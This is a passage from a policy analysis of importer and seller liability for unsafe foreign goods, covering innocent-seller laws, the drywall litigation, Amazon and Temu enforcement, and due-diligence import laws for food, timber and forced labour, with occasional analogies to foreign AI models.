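
Retailers complained that they were paying lawyers to defend products they had only sold. Many states responded with "innocent seller" laws, which release a seller that did not make the product or contribute to the defect. These laws generally have an exception for makers that the victim cannot sue or collect from. In Texas, a seller remains liable if the manufacturer is insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction. If a foreign manufacturer is served through the state's official channel and does not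 answer, the court must presume that it is outside the jurisdiction unless the seller can bring it in. New Jersey keeps the seller liable if the manufacturer has no known presence in the United States or no assets that a court could seize. The Newark wholesaler would therefore have to pay for burns from the chargers, since its only links to the factory are an email address and a bank account.

This exception gives sellers a reason to care who supplies them. A shop can expect to drop out of a lawsuit over an American brand's product, but it takes on the manufacturer's liability if the product came from an untraceable factory. The AI LEAD Act, a bill in the US Congress, would apply the same exception to AI systems.

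A foreign maker can be well known and still be beyond the reach of local courts. Robert Nicastro, a scrap metal worker in New Jersey, lost four fingers in 2001 to a shearing machine built by J. McIntyre Machinery, an English company. McIntyre had sold its machines through an exclusive distributor in Ohio, and its officials had attended American trade fairs. In June 2011 the US Supreme Court held by six votes to three that New Jersey's courts could not hear his claim against McIntyre (SCOTUSblog's *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011)). According to a summary by the legal publisher Justia, putting a product into the stream of commerce does not create jurisdiction if the defendant did not target the state (Justia's *J. McIntyre Machinery, Ltd. v. Nicastro* (2011)).

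Four of the six justices in the majority took that broad view. Stephen Breyer and Samuel Alito agreed only with the result, reasoning that a single sale in the state was too little under existing precedents. Breyer did not want to adopt a general rule without considering firms that sell worldwide from a website. Public Citizen's *Injury in the Stream of Commerce* (2014) notes that the court produced no majority opinion and that lower courts have had to work out which reasoning to follow. A court in Ohio might find enough of a connection to Moonshot if the company's paid service caused the harm. The connection would be much weaker if the harm came from a copy that someone downloaded from Hugging Face.

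The other obvious company for Nicastro to sue was the Ohio distributor, which had gone bankrupt in 2001. An innocent-seller exception can make a distributor liable for a foreign maker's product, but the injured person may still go uncompensated if the distributor is insolvent.

### Chinese drywall

The largest American test of this question involved plasterboard (drywall) from China. Builders imported large amounts of it during the housing boom of the mid-2000s and the rebuilding after Hurricane Katrina. Some of it gave off sulphur gases that corroded wiring, ruined air conditioners and smelled of rotten eggs. Owners began to sue in large numbers in 2009, and that June a judicial panel sent the federal cases to Judge Eldon Fallon in New Orleans. The owners sued the Chinese makers, as well as importers, distributors, builders, installers and their insurers.

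The two main groups of makers behaved very differently. Knauf, a German group whose Chinese subsidiaries had made some of the boards, had a business and a reputation to protect in the United States. It began a pilot repair programme in 2010 and agreed a general settlement in December 2011, which lawyers valued at about $1 billion.

Taishan Gypsum, part of a Chinese state-owned group, ignored the lawsuits. In 2010 Fallon awarded seven Virginia families $2.6 million in its absence. Taishan then appeared in court to argue that American courts had no jurisdiction over it. It lost on appeal in 2014, despite *Nicastro*, because it had dealt directly with American buyers. When it failed to attend a hearing about its assets that July, Fallon held it in contempt and barred it and its affiliates from doing business in the United States until it took part. In early 2015 it returned to court and paid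 the families. The group's state-owned parent avoided liability in 2016 by pleading sovereign immunity. In 2019, ten years after the litigation began, Taishan agreed to pay $248 million to settle most of the remaining claims.

Local firms paid sooner than the makers, but the makers paid most of the settlement money because distributors had neither the assets nor the insurance to rewire thousands of houses. Banner Supply, a Florida drywall distributor, and its insurers settled for about $55 million in 2011. Hundreds of builders, installers, suppliers and insurers joined a settlement of about $80 million the next year. Some builders, including Lennar, also repaired houses at their own expense and then sought to recover the money from their suppliers.

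The drywall cases therefore give only modest support for importer liability. The domestic firms were easy to sue, but Taishan responded because it lost access to the American market. Losing access mattered because Taishan and its affiliates wanted to keep selling there. A developer of open-weight models that earns little in the United States would have less to lose.

### Is a marketplace a seller?

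Innocent-seller laws apply only to sellers, and courts disagree about who counts as a seller. Morgan McMillan bought a television remote control on Amazon from a trader using the name "USA Shopping 7693". Her 19-month-old daughter swallowed the remote's battery, which permanently injured her oesophagus. The trader did not respond, and McMillan sued Amazon, which had stored the remote in its warehouse, taken the payment and shipped the parcel.

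In *Amazon.com v. McMillan* (2021), the Texas Supreme Court held that Amazon was not a seller of the remote control at issue because it had never held title to it. Under the court's reasoning, when an injury arises from a sale, the sellers are those who gave up title to the product at some point in the chain. The exception for unreachable makers did not help the family suing Amazon, because it preserves liability only for sellers. A year earlier, in *Bolger v. Amazon*, a California appeal court had reached the opposite result over a laptop battery that exploded, looking at Amazon's control over the sale instead of at who held title.

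Under the new EU directive, Amazon would not escape liability on the same facts just because it did not own the goods. A fulfilment service provider is by definition a firm that handles goods it does not own, so Amazon would be liable unless there was an importer or an authorised representative in the EU.

A claimant suing a host would struggle to meet the Texas test, because a customer who pays for access to a model never acquires title to anything. The claimant would also have to persuade the court that the model was a product, a question American courts are only starting to decide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother's product liability claims against the maker of the Character.AI chatbot go ahead, treating the app as a product so far as the claims concerned defects in its design. That case involved a company that had built the app itself, not one hosting somebody else's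 model.

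## How well have these duties been enforced?

Regulators enforce these duties fairly well against importers they can find, but badly against sellers abroad who ship goods directly to buyers. Official figures from the EU and the United States broadly support this. However, the figures are a better measure of inspectors' work than of danger, and some large firms that are easy to find also have poor records.

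### Alerts in the EU

When a national authority in the EU finds a dangerous product, it warns the others through Safety Gate, a shared alert system for goods other than food. Authorities filed 4,671 alerts in 2025, according to the European Commission (*Commission's 2025 Safety Gate Report shows increased action against dangerous products*, 2026). That was the most since the system began in 2003, 13 per cent more than in 2024 and over twice as many as in 2022. Cosmetics accounted for 36 per cent of the alerts, toys for 16 per cent, and electrical appliances and equipment for 11 per cent. Reported follow-up actions, such as withdrawals, recalls, refusals at the border and orders to remove online listings, rose 35 per cent from the year before to 5,794.

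Euronews (2026) reported that China was the country of origin in 2,006 of the alerts, or 43 per cent. Nearly three-quarters of the alerts concerned goods from outside the EU. Most of the rest concerned goods whose makers European inspectors could visit, including 614 alerts for goods from Italy and 288 for goods from Germany.

The Commission takes the record number of alerts as a sign that the system is becoming more effective. That may be right, but it is hard to tell from the count alone. Italy filed 1,193 alerts, Romania two and Greece none. Per head, Italy filed almost 200 times as many as Romania. Goods move freely between the two countries, so differences in product safety can hardly explain the gap. Italian authorities must be looking harder for unsafe products or reporting more of those they find.

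The alert counts also depend on how easy a problem is to detect. Almost eight in ten cosmetics alerts, about 1,300, concerned a single banned fragrance ingredient. These made up more than a quarter of alerts for all products. An inspector can often find this ingredient by reading the label, but finding a charger that overheats takes a laboratory. Each alert also covers one type of product, however many units the importer brought in.

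Britain's Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) is more cautious about the figures in its own database. Its *Product Safety Database report 2025 to 2026* does not compare one year with another, because the authorities that enter the data do not yet use the database consistently.

### Why test results mislead too

Failure rates from product tests can overstate how common dangerous products are when inspectors choose items that look suspect. Suppose a website sells 1,000 kinds of charger, of which 50, or 5 per cent, are dangerous. An inspector who can afford 40 tests buys the cheapest chargers with misspelt labels, and 24 fail. This is a useful result, because those 24 chargers can now come off sale, but the 60 per cent failure rate is twelve times the rate across the site.

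Much official testing targets the kinds of product that worry authorities, as it should. The Commission organises coordinated actions in which national authorities choose such products and test the same kinds together. It also organises "sweeps", in which authorities check many websites at the same time for breaches in one sector. Even a sweep that covered every listing would mainly find breaches visible on a screen, such as a missing warning or address.

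The same caution applies to American notices of violation, the letters in which the Consumer Product Safety Commission tells a firm that its goods break a rule. Most of these notices have long been for Chinese goods, but China also makes most of the toys that Americans buy, and toys are subject to more federal safety rules than most consumer goods. Nobody can tell from the notices whether Chinese goods fail more often without knowing how many Chinese and other products officials examined.

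### Nearly six billion parcels

The European Commission (2026) estimates that 5.9 billion low-value items entered the EU in 2025 in parcels sent directly to consumers, over 90 per cent of them from China. The 2024 figure was 4.6 billion, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Chinese e-commerce site Temu of violating digital law*.

Customs officers can check very few imported products for safety. Commission figures that circulated during the debate over customs reform put the share at roughly 80 in every million. That share covers all imports, and officers choose their checks by risk, so they should find more dangerous goods than random checks would. Still, a seller who posts one charger at a time can expect never to have one inspected.

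The size of the consignment matters as much as the number of officers. If a laboratory charges €500 to test a charger, the Rotterdam wholesaler can spread the cost over 5,000 chargers, at 10 cents each. Testing a single charger sent by post costs many times its price. An officer who stops the wholesaler's batch keeps 5,000 chargers out of people's homes, while stopping a parcel keeps out only one, and the factory can post another.

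EU law requires a direct seller to name a responsible person in the EU, but a seller can easily print a false name. An officer inspecting a parcel can see whether it carries an address, but it takes a letter or a visit to learn whether the firm exists, has agreed to act for the seller, or has more than a letterbox. The Commission's headline figures sort alerts by product, risk and country, so they don't show how many responsible persons are missing or invented. Lawmakers evidently thought that some were of little use. The customs reform requires a platform or seller without an establishment in the EU to appoint a representative with certified trusted-trader status, a condition that the law firm King & Spalding describes as a way to discourage shell entities. To be certified, a firm must show a clean customs record and enough money to meet its obligations, so it is less likely to be unable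 to pay if a court finds it liable.

Sellers can also relist products that an authority has removed from sale. In 2025, a Commission program that searches websites for products already listed in Safety Gate scanned over 1.6 million sites and found more than 20,800 such products. An importer that withdraws a charger clears its own stock and its customers' shelves, but the factory can keep offering the same charger through another website.

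### Temu and Shein

The best-documented European cases concern two online marketplaces, Temu and Shein, which built their business on cheap goods from China. Temu averaged 93.7 million monthly users in the EU by 2025. The Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, requires companies of that size to assess and reduce the risks their services create.

In May 2026 the European Commission fined Temu €200 million for an inadequate risk assessment (*Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*, 2026). An independent testing organisation had bought goods on Temu anonymously for the Commission. A "very high percentage" of the selected chargers failed basic safety tests, and a high percentage of the baby toys contained too much of some chemical or had detachable parts that could suffocate a child. Data from customs and inspectors also showed high rates of non-compliance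 in the categories they had tested. The announcement did not give any of the percentages.

In 2025 the German consumer organisation Stiftung Warentest and partner groups in other countries bought 162 products from Temu and Shein, including USB chargers and baby toys, and found that 110 broke EU rules. They chose kinds of product that are dangerous when badly made, so the two-thirds failure rate may not hold for everything sold on the two sites. Even so, the result makes it hard to believe that either company was checking chargers carefully.

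Temu was fined, in effect, for not examining its own listings. Its assessment relied on general information about online shopping instead of tests and reports about those listings. Ramakrishnan's worry about developers who prefer not to know applies here as well, and the fine suggests that regulators can respond by penalising the failure to search. The fine was not crippling, though, at about €2 per monthly user.

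On 26 October the Commission accepted Temu's corrective plan. According to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026), the plan has five measures, including a risk analysis specific to Temu and a study of whether its recommendations spread illegal goods. Temu has four months to produce an interim assessment.

Three weeks later, the European Commission announced a second set of preliminary findings, about what Temu does to reduce the risk (*Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*). Temu asks sellers for test reports on very few of its products and often doesn't read the reports it receives, according to The Brussels Times' *Temu faces monumental fines as EU flags weak safeguards for unsafe products* (2026). It classes toys, electronics and cosmetics as high-risk but does not inspect them first. A trader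 can commit many serious infringements before Temu suspends a store, and can then continue selling through other stores. Temu may still contest these findings. If the Commission confirms them, it could fine Temu up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. On 26 November Temu also agreed to change its commercial practices in the EU, according to Euronews' *Temu agrees to change commercial practices in EU, says Commission* (2026).

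Shein's case is less advanced. In late 2025 French officials found childlike sex dolls on its marketplace, and the government asked a Paris court to suspend the site. The court refused that December, ruling that a suspension would be disproportionate because Shein had already removed the goods. The Commission opened formal proceedings against Shein under the Digital Services Act in February 2026.

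Neither company has faced claims as an importer in these proceedings. An importer must make sure that each product is safe, but a platform needs only a reasonable system for limiting illegal goods. The Commission can therefore win its case against Temu without deciding who should have checked any particular charger, and winning would not help a family whose charger started a fire.

### Making the platform the importer

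The new customs code closes part of this gap by treating platforms and sellers as importers of the goods they send directly from abroad. Parliament gave its final approval on 16 September 2026. A company that repeatedly ignores the rules faces a fine of at least 1 per cent of the value of the goods it imported into the EU in the previous twelve months, The Brussels Times reported, and at most 6 per cent. If such a platform had imported €10 billion of goods, its fine would be between €100 million and €600 million. In the worst cases, authorities may also restrict access to the platform.

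As part of the reform, the EU has also charged a €2 handling fee since 1 November for each type of item in a parcel from outside the bloc. A parcel of two hats and ten T-shirts, for example, incurs €4 in handling fees (Hürriyet Daily News, *EU's new levy on parcels kicks in*, 2026). The fee comes on top of a €3 customs duty that began in July for parcels worth less than €150. The duty is temporary, but the fee is permanent and is supposed to pay for safety checks, according to Van Dessel (2026), in *EU to introduce handling fee on small parcels coming into the bloc*. If 5.9 billion items a year kept arriving and the fee were charged once on each, it would raise nearly €12 billion. The fee is also meant to reduce the number of parcels, and presumably will.

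According to King & Spalding, sellers may pay a reduced fee if they ship goods into the EU in bulk and send them to customers from a warehouse there. Customs can then hold the bulk consignment, as it can with the Rotterdam wholesaler's chargers.

It is too early to judge any of this by results. The reform relies on a data hub that will not open for e-commerce until 2028. In March 2026 the Commission said that it would also update the wider rules on product inspection in a European Product Act later that year. BEUC is demanding that this law count marketplaces as economic operators.

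### American importers that answered and sellers that did not

The CPSC has had successes against importers with people and assets in the United States. The Chinese manufacturer Gree sold dehumidifiers there through an American company, Gree USA. Some overheated and caught fire, and the companies kept selling them for months after learning of the fires. They recalled the machines in 2013 and paid a civil penalty of $15.45 million in 2016. In 2021 the Gree companies agreed to pay $91 million in the first criminal case against a corporation under the Consumer Product Safety Act. In 2023 a Los Angeles jury convicted two Gree USA executives, Simon Chu and Charley Loh, of failing to report the danger, and in 2025 a judge sentenced each to more than three years in prison.

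The Gree case is strong evidence that importer duties can be enforced. Prosecutors could try Chu and Loh because both lived in California. The case also forced Gree, the Chinese parent, to pay because it wanted to keep selling in America, much as Taishan did in the drywall litigation. But enforcement was slow. The prison sentences came twelve years after the recall, and hundreds of fires had started by then.

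When a seller has nobody in the country, the commission often has to settle for a public warning, which it issues on its own authority if a firm does not answer or will not agree to a recall. Late in 2023 it told consumers to stop using toy magnets that a Chinese seller called Doraemon offered on Amazon. Seven people had died after swallowing magnets, according to Claims Journal's *Agency Puts Onus on Amazon for Sale of Hazardous Third-Party Products* (2024). A warning does not provide a refund, and parents who miss it keep the magnets. The commission issued only a handful of these warnings a year in the 2010s and several dozen a year by 2023.

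The government has occasionally gone further. In 2026 it asked a federal court in Washington to block the import and sale of Lakkzoom immersion water heaters, which had allegedly caused hundreds of home fires. Law360's *US Seeks Mandatory Recall Of Immersion Water Heaters* describes the provision the government relied on as rarely used. Even if the court granted the whole request, officials would still have to find the heaters among other imports.

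The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) has long been short of the means to enforce these duties. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the CPSC lacked access to customs data that could have helped it choose shipments to inspect. In 2020, during the pandemic, the commission withdrew its inspectors from the ports for several months. Electronic filing of certificates, which began in July 2026, gives officials the kind of advance data the auditors had in mind, but only for products covered by a safety rule.

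American recalls have risen as well. The claims company Sedgwick counted 414 recalls of consumer products in 2025, the most in more than a decade, according to Claims Journal (2026). Like the Safety Gate record, the increase could reflect more dangerous goods or more active officials. The count leaves out sellers who refused to recall anything.

### The Amazon order

In July 2021 the commission brought a case to hold Amazon responsible for products from such sellers. The case covered more than 400,000 items that outside sellers had sold through Amazon's warehouses. The items were faulty carbon monoxide detectors, hair dryers without protection against electrocution, and children's sleepwear that broke flammability rules.

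Amazon had already contacted buyers. The commission considered the messages inadequate because they did not contain the word "recall", left out critical information and gave people too little reason to return or destroy the goods (New Hampshire Public Radio (2024)). Amazon argued that it was only a logistics provider and was not responsible for the safety of what others sold through its warehouses. The commission unanimously rejected this argument in July 2024. In its ruling, quoted by Consumer Reports, it cited Amazon's control over pricing, payment, packaging, delivery, returns and refunds.

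The final order followed in January 2025. Amazon must publish the recall notices on the day the commission issues them, according to CPSC's *Amazon Ordered to Implement Notification and Refund Remedies*. Modern Distribution Management's *Labeled a Distributor, Amazon Given Hazardous Products Remediation Orders* adds that Amazon must refund the full price to any buyer who proves that the product has been destroyed or thrown away, and must send monthly progress reports for five years. Proof of disposal is a sensible substitute for a return, because few people will mail back a $15 hair dryer but many would cut the cord and photograph it to get a refund.

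Amazon sued in March 2025, objecting that the commission had pursued a single company to expand its power over marketplaces when it could have clarified the law or made a general rule (Amazon 2025). On 24 November 2026 a federal court in Maryland ruled for the commission and dismissed the challenge (CPSC). Amazon said it had already carried out many of the remedies and was reviewing its options, according to Morningstar's *Judge Dismisses Amazon Challenge to Consumer Product Safety Commission Orders* (2026), so an appeal is possible.

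In McMillan's case, by contrast, a Texas decision held that the same kind of warehouse service did not make Amazon a seller, so the injured child's family could not recover from it. The outcomes differ because importer liability has two meanings, and Amazon can have a distributor's duty to run a recall without being liable for damages in every state. The recall duty is more useful to a regulator, since a single order reached the customers of many sellers whom the commission would otherwise have had to pursue one by one. But establishing it took more than five years, against a company that could afford to contest every step.

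### How many recalled products come back

Most recalled products that have reached people's homes are never returned or repaired. CPSC staff told a workshop in 2017 that recalls had corrected about 65 per cent of affected products overall, counting refunds, repairs and destroyed stock, but only about 6 per cent of those already in consumers' hands.

Together, the two rates imply that a recall mostly recovers unsold stock. Suppose the Newark wholesaler and its shops still hold 3,000 of their 5,000 chargers when the recall starts. They can pull back all 3,000, but at the 6 per cent rate, only about 120 owners of the other 2,000 will respond. The recall will have dealt with 62 per cent of the chargers, but about 1,880 will still be with their owners.

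The low rate somewhat exaggerates the failure, because some owners throw a cheap product away without telling anyone. But when the Commission proposed the General Product Safety Regulation in 2021, it reported that about a third of consumers kept using products after seeing a recall notice. The regulation's rules on plain headlines and direct messages are meant to lower that share.

Recalls work worst at getting products back from consumers, which matters when comparing importers with direct sellers. A charger posted from Shenzhen goes straight to the consumer, so there is no unsold stock in the country to pull back. Even a direct seller that cooperated fully would have to get the product back from consumers. Much the same holds for an open-weight model, since a host that stops offering it removes only its own copy.

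### Do a few large importers do better?

The evidence suggests that these duties are easier to enforce against large importers, mainly because checking their goods takes less work. A regulator can test one sample on behalf of thousands of buyers, stop a whole batch, and threaten a firm that has something to lose. The Gree prosecutions and the Amazon order both depended on a defendant the authorities could find. The commission had no comparable leverage over the seller of the magnets.

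Recent American experience suggests that governments can also move trade from one route to the other. Parcels worth up to $800 used to enter the United States duty-free with little paperwork, and customs counted about 1.4 billion of them in the 2024 fiscal year. The government ended the exemption for goods from China and Hong Kong in May 2025 and for other countries that August. In response, Temu stopped shipping directly from China to American customers and sold from warehouses in the United States. The exemption concerned tariffs, and small parcels always had to meet safety rules, but ending it probably did more to put goods where inspectors can find them than years of warnings did.

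Storing goods in an American warehouse does not guarantee a responsible importer, however. American customs law allows a foreign company to import goods in its own name if it appoints an agent in the country and posts a bond. The bond secures customs debt, not compensation for people injured by the product. Local storage also does not make a marketplace's many small sellers as careful as a responsible wholesaler.

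Even large importers with ample money and expertise have had serious failures. In August 2007 the toy company Mattel recalled about 20 million toys made in China. Some had lead paint, but most had small magnets that could come loose, a fault in Mattel's own design. Mattel paid a civil penalty of $2.3 million over the lead paint, roughly a dollar for each toy concerned. After the recalls, Congress concluded that importers' own checks were not enough, and in 2008 it required independent laboratory tests for children's products.

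Temu is a harder case for the argument. It is one company with a European office and a lot of money to lose, and its regulator has already fined it, but the Commission still finds that it hardly checks its sellers' test reports. Temu's size made it easy to pursue, but it had no importer's duty to make sure that each product was safe. The best test of the idea so far will be whether Temu behaves better once it has that duty.

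Nobody has directly compared the safety of goods supplied by importers with that of goods sold directly from abroad. A fair study would buy the same kinds of product at random from shops supplied by importers and from sellers abroad, and test them in the same laboratory. The Commission's tests covered goods from Temu that its investigators had selected. Goods sold directly are also cheaper, and a cheap charger may be worse whoever brings it in. The evidence shows only that an authority can get much more of a dangerous product off the market if a few firms in its territory still hold the stock.

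## Have stricter import laws done better?

The Rotterdam wholesaler can find an overheating charger by testing it, but testing a plank will not show whether the logger had a permit, and testing a shirt will not show whether the people who picked the cotton were free to leave. Similarly, an importer of a foreign AI model can run the model but cannot see how the developer trained it.

Three import laws deal with this by making the importer investigate the producer: the American Foreign Supplier Verification Program for food, the EU Timber Regulation, and the American Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act. The Uyghur Act has probably changed what importers buy more than the other two have. It is also the strictest, but it differs from them in so many ways that it is hard to tell which of its rules caused the change.

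### Checking a foreign food supplier

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cannot visit most of the foreign farms and factories that supply American shops. The Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011 set it targets for foreign inspections, but the Government Accountability Office (GAO)'s *Food Safety* (2025) found that it has consistently missed them. The agency fails to inspect 95 per cent of the foreign facilities it is responsible for, according to Food Processing's *GAO Releases a Critical Assessment of FDA's Ability to Inspect* (2025).

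The same act gave importers part of the job. Under the Foreign Supplier Verification Program, a Texas firm that imports limes, for example, must write down the hazards limes can carry, such as salmonella or pesticide residues. It must also review the grower's safety record and decide how to verify that the grower controls those hazards. If a hazard could kill or seriously injure someone, the usual method is a yearly audit at the grower's site, though the importer may rely on tests or the grower's records instead if it justifies that choice in writing. If the grower falls short, the importer must make sure the problem is fixed or stop buying.

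FDA inspectors then visit the importer's office and ask for the file. Their most common citation is for having no programme. They issued it 340 times in the 2019 fiscal year, according to Food Safety News' *Foreign supplier verification most common violation in FDA food facility inspections* (2020), and 514 times in 2020, when the pandemic had halted most other food inspections but officials could still examine importers' files remotely. Quality Assurance Magazine's *Top Five FDA Citations 2020* adds that inspectors cited a missing or inadequate hazard analysis only 104 times that year. Inspectors can spot a missing file much more easily than a bad one, so these numbers probably understate how many importers have a file that would not protect anybody.

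Enforcement is slow. Food Safety News' *FDA issues warning letters to four companies for foreign supplier verification failures* (2025) reports that a company often has months or years to correct problems before it gets a letter. Importers can normally keep bringing in food during this time. The FDA inspected one Florida produce importer in June 2021, September 2022 and March 2026 before sending the warning letter *Full Fresh Produce LLC* (2026). Another importer told the agency it would have its documents ready in a year or less (FDA's *ISA Produce Corporation* (2026)). A third had not replied to the inspectors' findings six weeks after receiving them (FDA's *East Bay Wholesale Corporation* (2025)).

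The FDA does have a stronger power. It can refuse food from an importer that breaks the programme's rules, and it keeps a public "import alert" that names firms. Officers may detain the named firms' shipments without examining them. An importer on the alert loses its business until it complies. But the agency uses this power after an importer fails an inspection, so an uninspected importer can sell food for years without checking any supplier.

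It is unclear whether the programme has made imported food safer. The FDA has not developed goals or measures to show that its inspections keep the food supply safe, according to CIDRAP's *GAO to FDA*, a University of Minnesota news report on the audit. Inspections of food and cosmetics firms of all kinds rose from about 10,200 in the 2024 fiscal year to 11,800 in 2025, while warning letters fell from 148 to 93 (Reed Smith's *FDA Inspections in 2025*). The drop in warning letters despite more inspections could mean better compliance or a more lenient agency.

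### Due diligence on timber

The EU Timber Regulation has applied since March 2013. It bans illegally harvested timber from the EU market and requires the firm that first sells timber there, usually an importer or a forest owner, to exercise "due diligence". An importer of teak must collect information on the species, the supplier and the country of harvest, then assess the risk that the teak came from illegal logging. If the risk is more than negligible, the importer must reduce it to that level, for example by demanding more documents or changing supplier. If it cannot, it must not sell the teak. Firms further down the chain only have to record whom they bought from and sold to.

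About 143,000 importers in the EU have this duty. The European Commission's *Fitness Check on Regulation (EU) No 995/2010* (2021), an evaluation of the law, reports that national authorities made 3,976 checks on them between 2017 and 2019. At that rate, the average importer would be checked about once every 72 years. Authorities choose whom to check by risk, so a teak importer would be checked sooner than a firm buying Norwegian pine. Still, WWF (2019) found that 14 of the 16 member states it reviewed checked between 0.33 and 3.1 per cent of their importers a year.

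The table combines those checks with the numbers of importers in the European Commission's *Biennial report for the period March 2017* (2020).

| Country | Importers | Checks on importers over two years | Checks per 100 importers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 30,210 | 1,838 | 6.1 |
| Germany | 27,000 | 452 | 1.7 |
| Spain | 6,000 | 268 | 4.5 |
| Romania | 161 | 161 | 100 |

Countries count importers differently, and Romania's perfect score may only mean that it counted just the firms it had checked. Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Ireland and the Netherlands each had two or three full-time staff for the whole regulation, and Luxembourg had the equivalent of one-eighth of a full-time employee.

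The checks led to 762 enforcement actions over imported timber. More than half were notices telling the importer to improve its procedures, and 272 were administrative fines. Officials seized timber six times and suspended a firm's trade four times. The maximum fine was €100,000 in Austria and Romania, €1 million in Spain and the Netherlands, and higher in Belgium and Estonia, while Sweden set no limit. Actual fines were mostly small. A Swedish firm that relied on a certificate from a Myanmar merchants' federation paid 17,000 kronor, about $1,700, and the first British firm to be penalised paid £5,000, according to the reference page *EU Timber Regulation (EUTR)*. The largest total fine listed there is €80,000.

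### Did the timber rules work?

The Commission's evaluators compared imports from high-risk and low-risk countries before and after the regulation took effect. Their controls were similar countries without such a law and wood products the regulation did not cover. They tentatively concluded that the regulation had cut imports of illegally harvested timber by 12 to 29 per cent, a respectable effect for so few checks. This is the only estimate of its kind for any of the three laws. But the control group was small, and the method uses a country's general risk as a stand-in for illegality, so it cannot detect importers switching from a legal to an illegal supplier in the same country.

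The clearest failure is teak from Myanmar. Since September 2017 an EU expert group of national officials has advised importers not to sell it, because importers could not reduce the risk that it was illegally harvested to a negligible level. Courts in several countries heard cases against teak importers. Imports from Myanmar still more than doubled between 2014 and 2021, and some of the trade allegedly moved to member states with laxer enforcement.

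The European Commission's evaluation gives several reasons. "Negligible risk" is a subjective standard, and prosecutors struggled to prove that an importer had misjudged it. Some customs offices refused to share import data with the timber inspectors, so the inspectors could not tell whom to inspect. Without clear evidence, authorities could not halt sales of timber already on the market. Importers tended to collect more documents from their existing suppliers instead of finding safer ones, as one would expect when officials inspect files and rarely trace wood.

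The regulation also let importers have private "monitoring organisations" run their checks. Few did, partly because these organisations had to report a client's significant or repeated failures to the authorities. Meanwhile the EU was negotiating with producing countries to have their governments license legal timber, which would have spared importers the investigation. Fifteen countries entered the process, and the EU and its members spent about €1.5 billion, but by 2021 only Indonesia was issuing licences.

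ClientEarth, an environmental law charity, argues that these failures are evidence of weak enforcement, not of ineffective due diligence. It has a point about staffing and customs data, but the law itself was also partly to blame, since even a well-staffed authority would have had to persuade a judge that a risk was more than negligible.

### Why the EU delayed the deforestation law

The EU passed a replacement in May 2023. According to the reference page *EU Regulation on Deforestation-free Products (EUDR)*, it covers wood, cattle, cocoa, coffee, oil palm, rubber and soy, and many products made from them. Importers must show that their goods did not come from recently deforested land. They must give the coordinates of the plots where the crop grew and file a statement in an EU database before customs will release the goods. This meets one of the evaluators' complaints, because a signed statement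 gives prosecutors a specific claim to disprove. As adopted, the law also requires authorities to check a minimum share of firms each year, up to 9 per cent of those buying from high-risk countries.

The EU's deforestation law was due to start on 30 December 2024. The EU first delayed it by a year to give companies and authorities more time to prepare (Sola Perez, *Complying with regulations on trade in commodities and derived products*). In 2025 it delayed the law again. Businesses had complained about how many statements they would have to file, according to a European Commission document from that year, and the Commission feared that the volume would overwhelm the database. Exporting countries such as Brazil and Indonesia also objected. The law is now due to start on 30 December 2026 for large and medium-sized firms and on 30 June 2027 for most smaller ones (Mercer 2026, *EU deforestation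 deadline puts coffee traceability to the test*).

The two delays show how much work it takes to meet a demand for better evidence, but they do not show that the new design is wrong. A coffee importer that once bought through a trading house now needs the location of every smallholding that supplies it, and thousands of firms need this kind of information at the same time.

### Presuming forced labour

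Congress passed the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act in December 2021, and it took effect in June 2022. It concerns Xinjiang, a region of western China where the government has detained Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities and placed many of them in state labour schemes. American law had banned imports made with forced labour since 1930, but officials needed evidence about particular goods or producers to enforce the ban. The new act instead presumes that anything made wholly or partly in Xinjiang, or by a firm on a public list, involves forced labour. By January 2025 the list named 144 firms.

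US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) can hold a shipment at the port if it suspects a link to Xinjiang. To get the goods released, the importer can show that they contain nothing from the region or from a listed firm, which means documenting the supply chain back to the raw materials. Alternatively, the importer can accept that the act applies and prove that no forced labour was involved. CBP's *Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act Statistics* gives the standard for this proof as "clear and convincing evidence", well above the ordinary standard in American civil cases. Meeting it is close to impossible because nobody can interview workers in Xinjiang freely.

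By December 2023 customs had stopped 6,315 shipments worth $2.2 billion. It had released 2,724 and denied entry to 2,547, with the rest pending (CBP's *Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act Enforcement Statistics* (2023)). The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) reports that the total had passed 18,000 by early 2026. It also reports that customs stopped about 7,325 shipments in the 2025 fiscal year, over 50 per cent more than the year before, and released only about 6.5 per cent of them. Customs had released 43 per cent of the shipments it stopped up to the end of 2023. Officers may have become better at choosing which shipments to stop, or more importers may have given up without contesting the decision.

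As customs stopped more shipments, their average value fell from about $350,000 up to December 2023 to about $143,000 over the next 20 months. Solar panels made up most of the value, according to Reuters.

Enforcement then fell sharply. In July 2025 customs stopped 14 shipments, compared with a monthly average of about 600 that fiscal year. In the last quarter of 2025 it flagged goods worth $69 million (Miller (2026), in *CBP Updates UFLPA Statistics Dashboard*), down from a quarterly average of over $350 million in the 2023 fiscal year. Morgan Lewis' *Recent Trade Actions by US Government Signal Renewed Focus on Forced Labor* (2026) reports signs of a revival in June 2026, including new guidance for importers.

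### What importers did

*Assessing the Impact of the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, is the fullest independent assessment of the law. It calls the law's impact enormous, but it also advocates stricter enforcement, so its examples are better evidence than its overall judgment.

Some of the evidence that stricter import laws work is strong. American imports of vinyl flooring fell 48 per cent year on year after customs began holding flooring it suspected of containing Xinjiang plastic, and American flooring companies changed suppliers. The BBC tested tomato paste labelled as Italian and found Chinese tomatoes in some packs sold in Britain and the EU, but in none sold in the United States. Xinjiang's share of world capacity for solar-grade polysilicon, the main material in solar panels, fell from about 41 per cent to 24.8 per cent after 2021, although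 the American industry had started to move away from Xinjiang before the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act passed.

Researchers reported in 2022 that a German carmaker was buying parts from a Chinese firm involved in the labour schemes, but the carmaker acted only after the US government listed the firm in December 2023. It then told customs that cars on their way to American ports contained one of the firm's parts, and received permission to replace it in port.

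Yet 68 per cent of companies in a 2023 survey by the accounting firm KPMG reviewed only the first or second tier of their supply chains. Forced labour in Xinjiang is more likely to be several tiers back, in a cotton field or a silicon smelter.

### Goods that go another way

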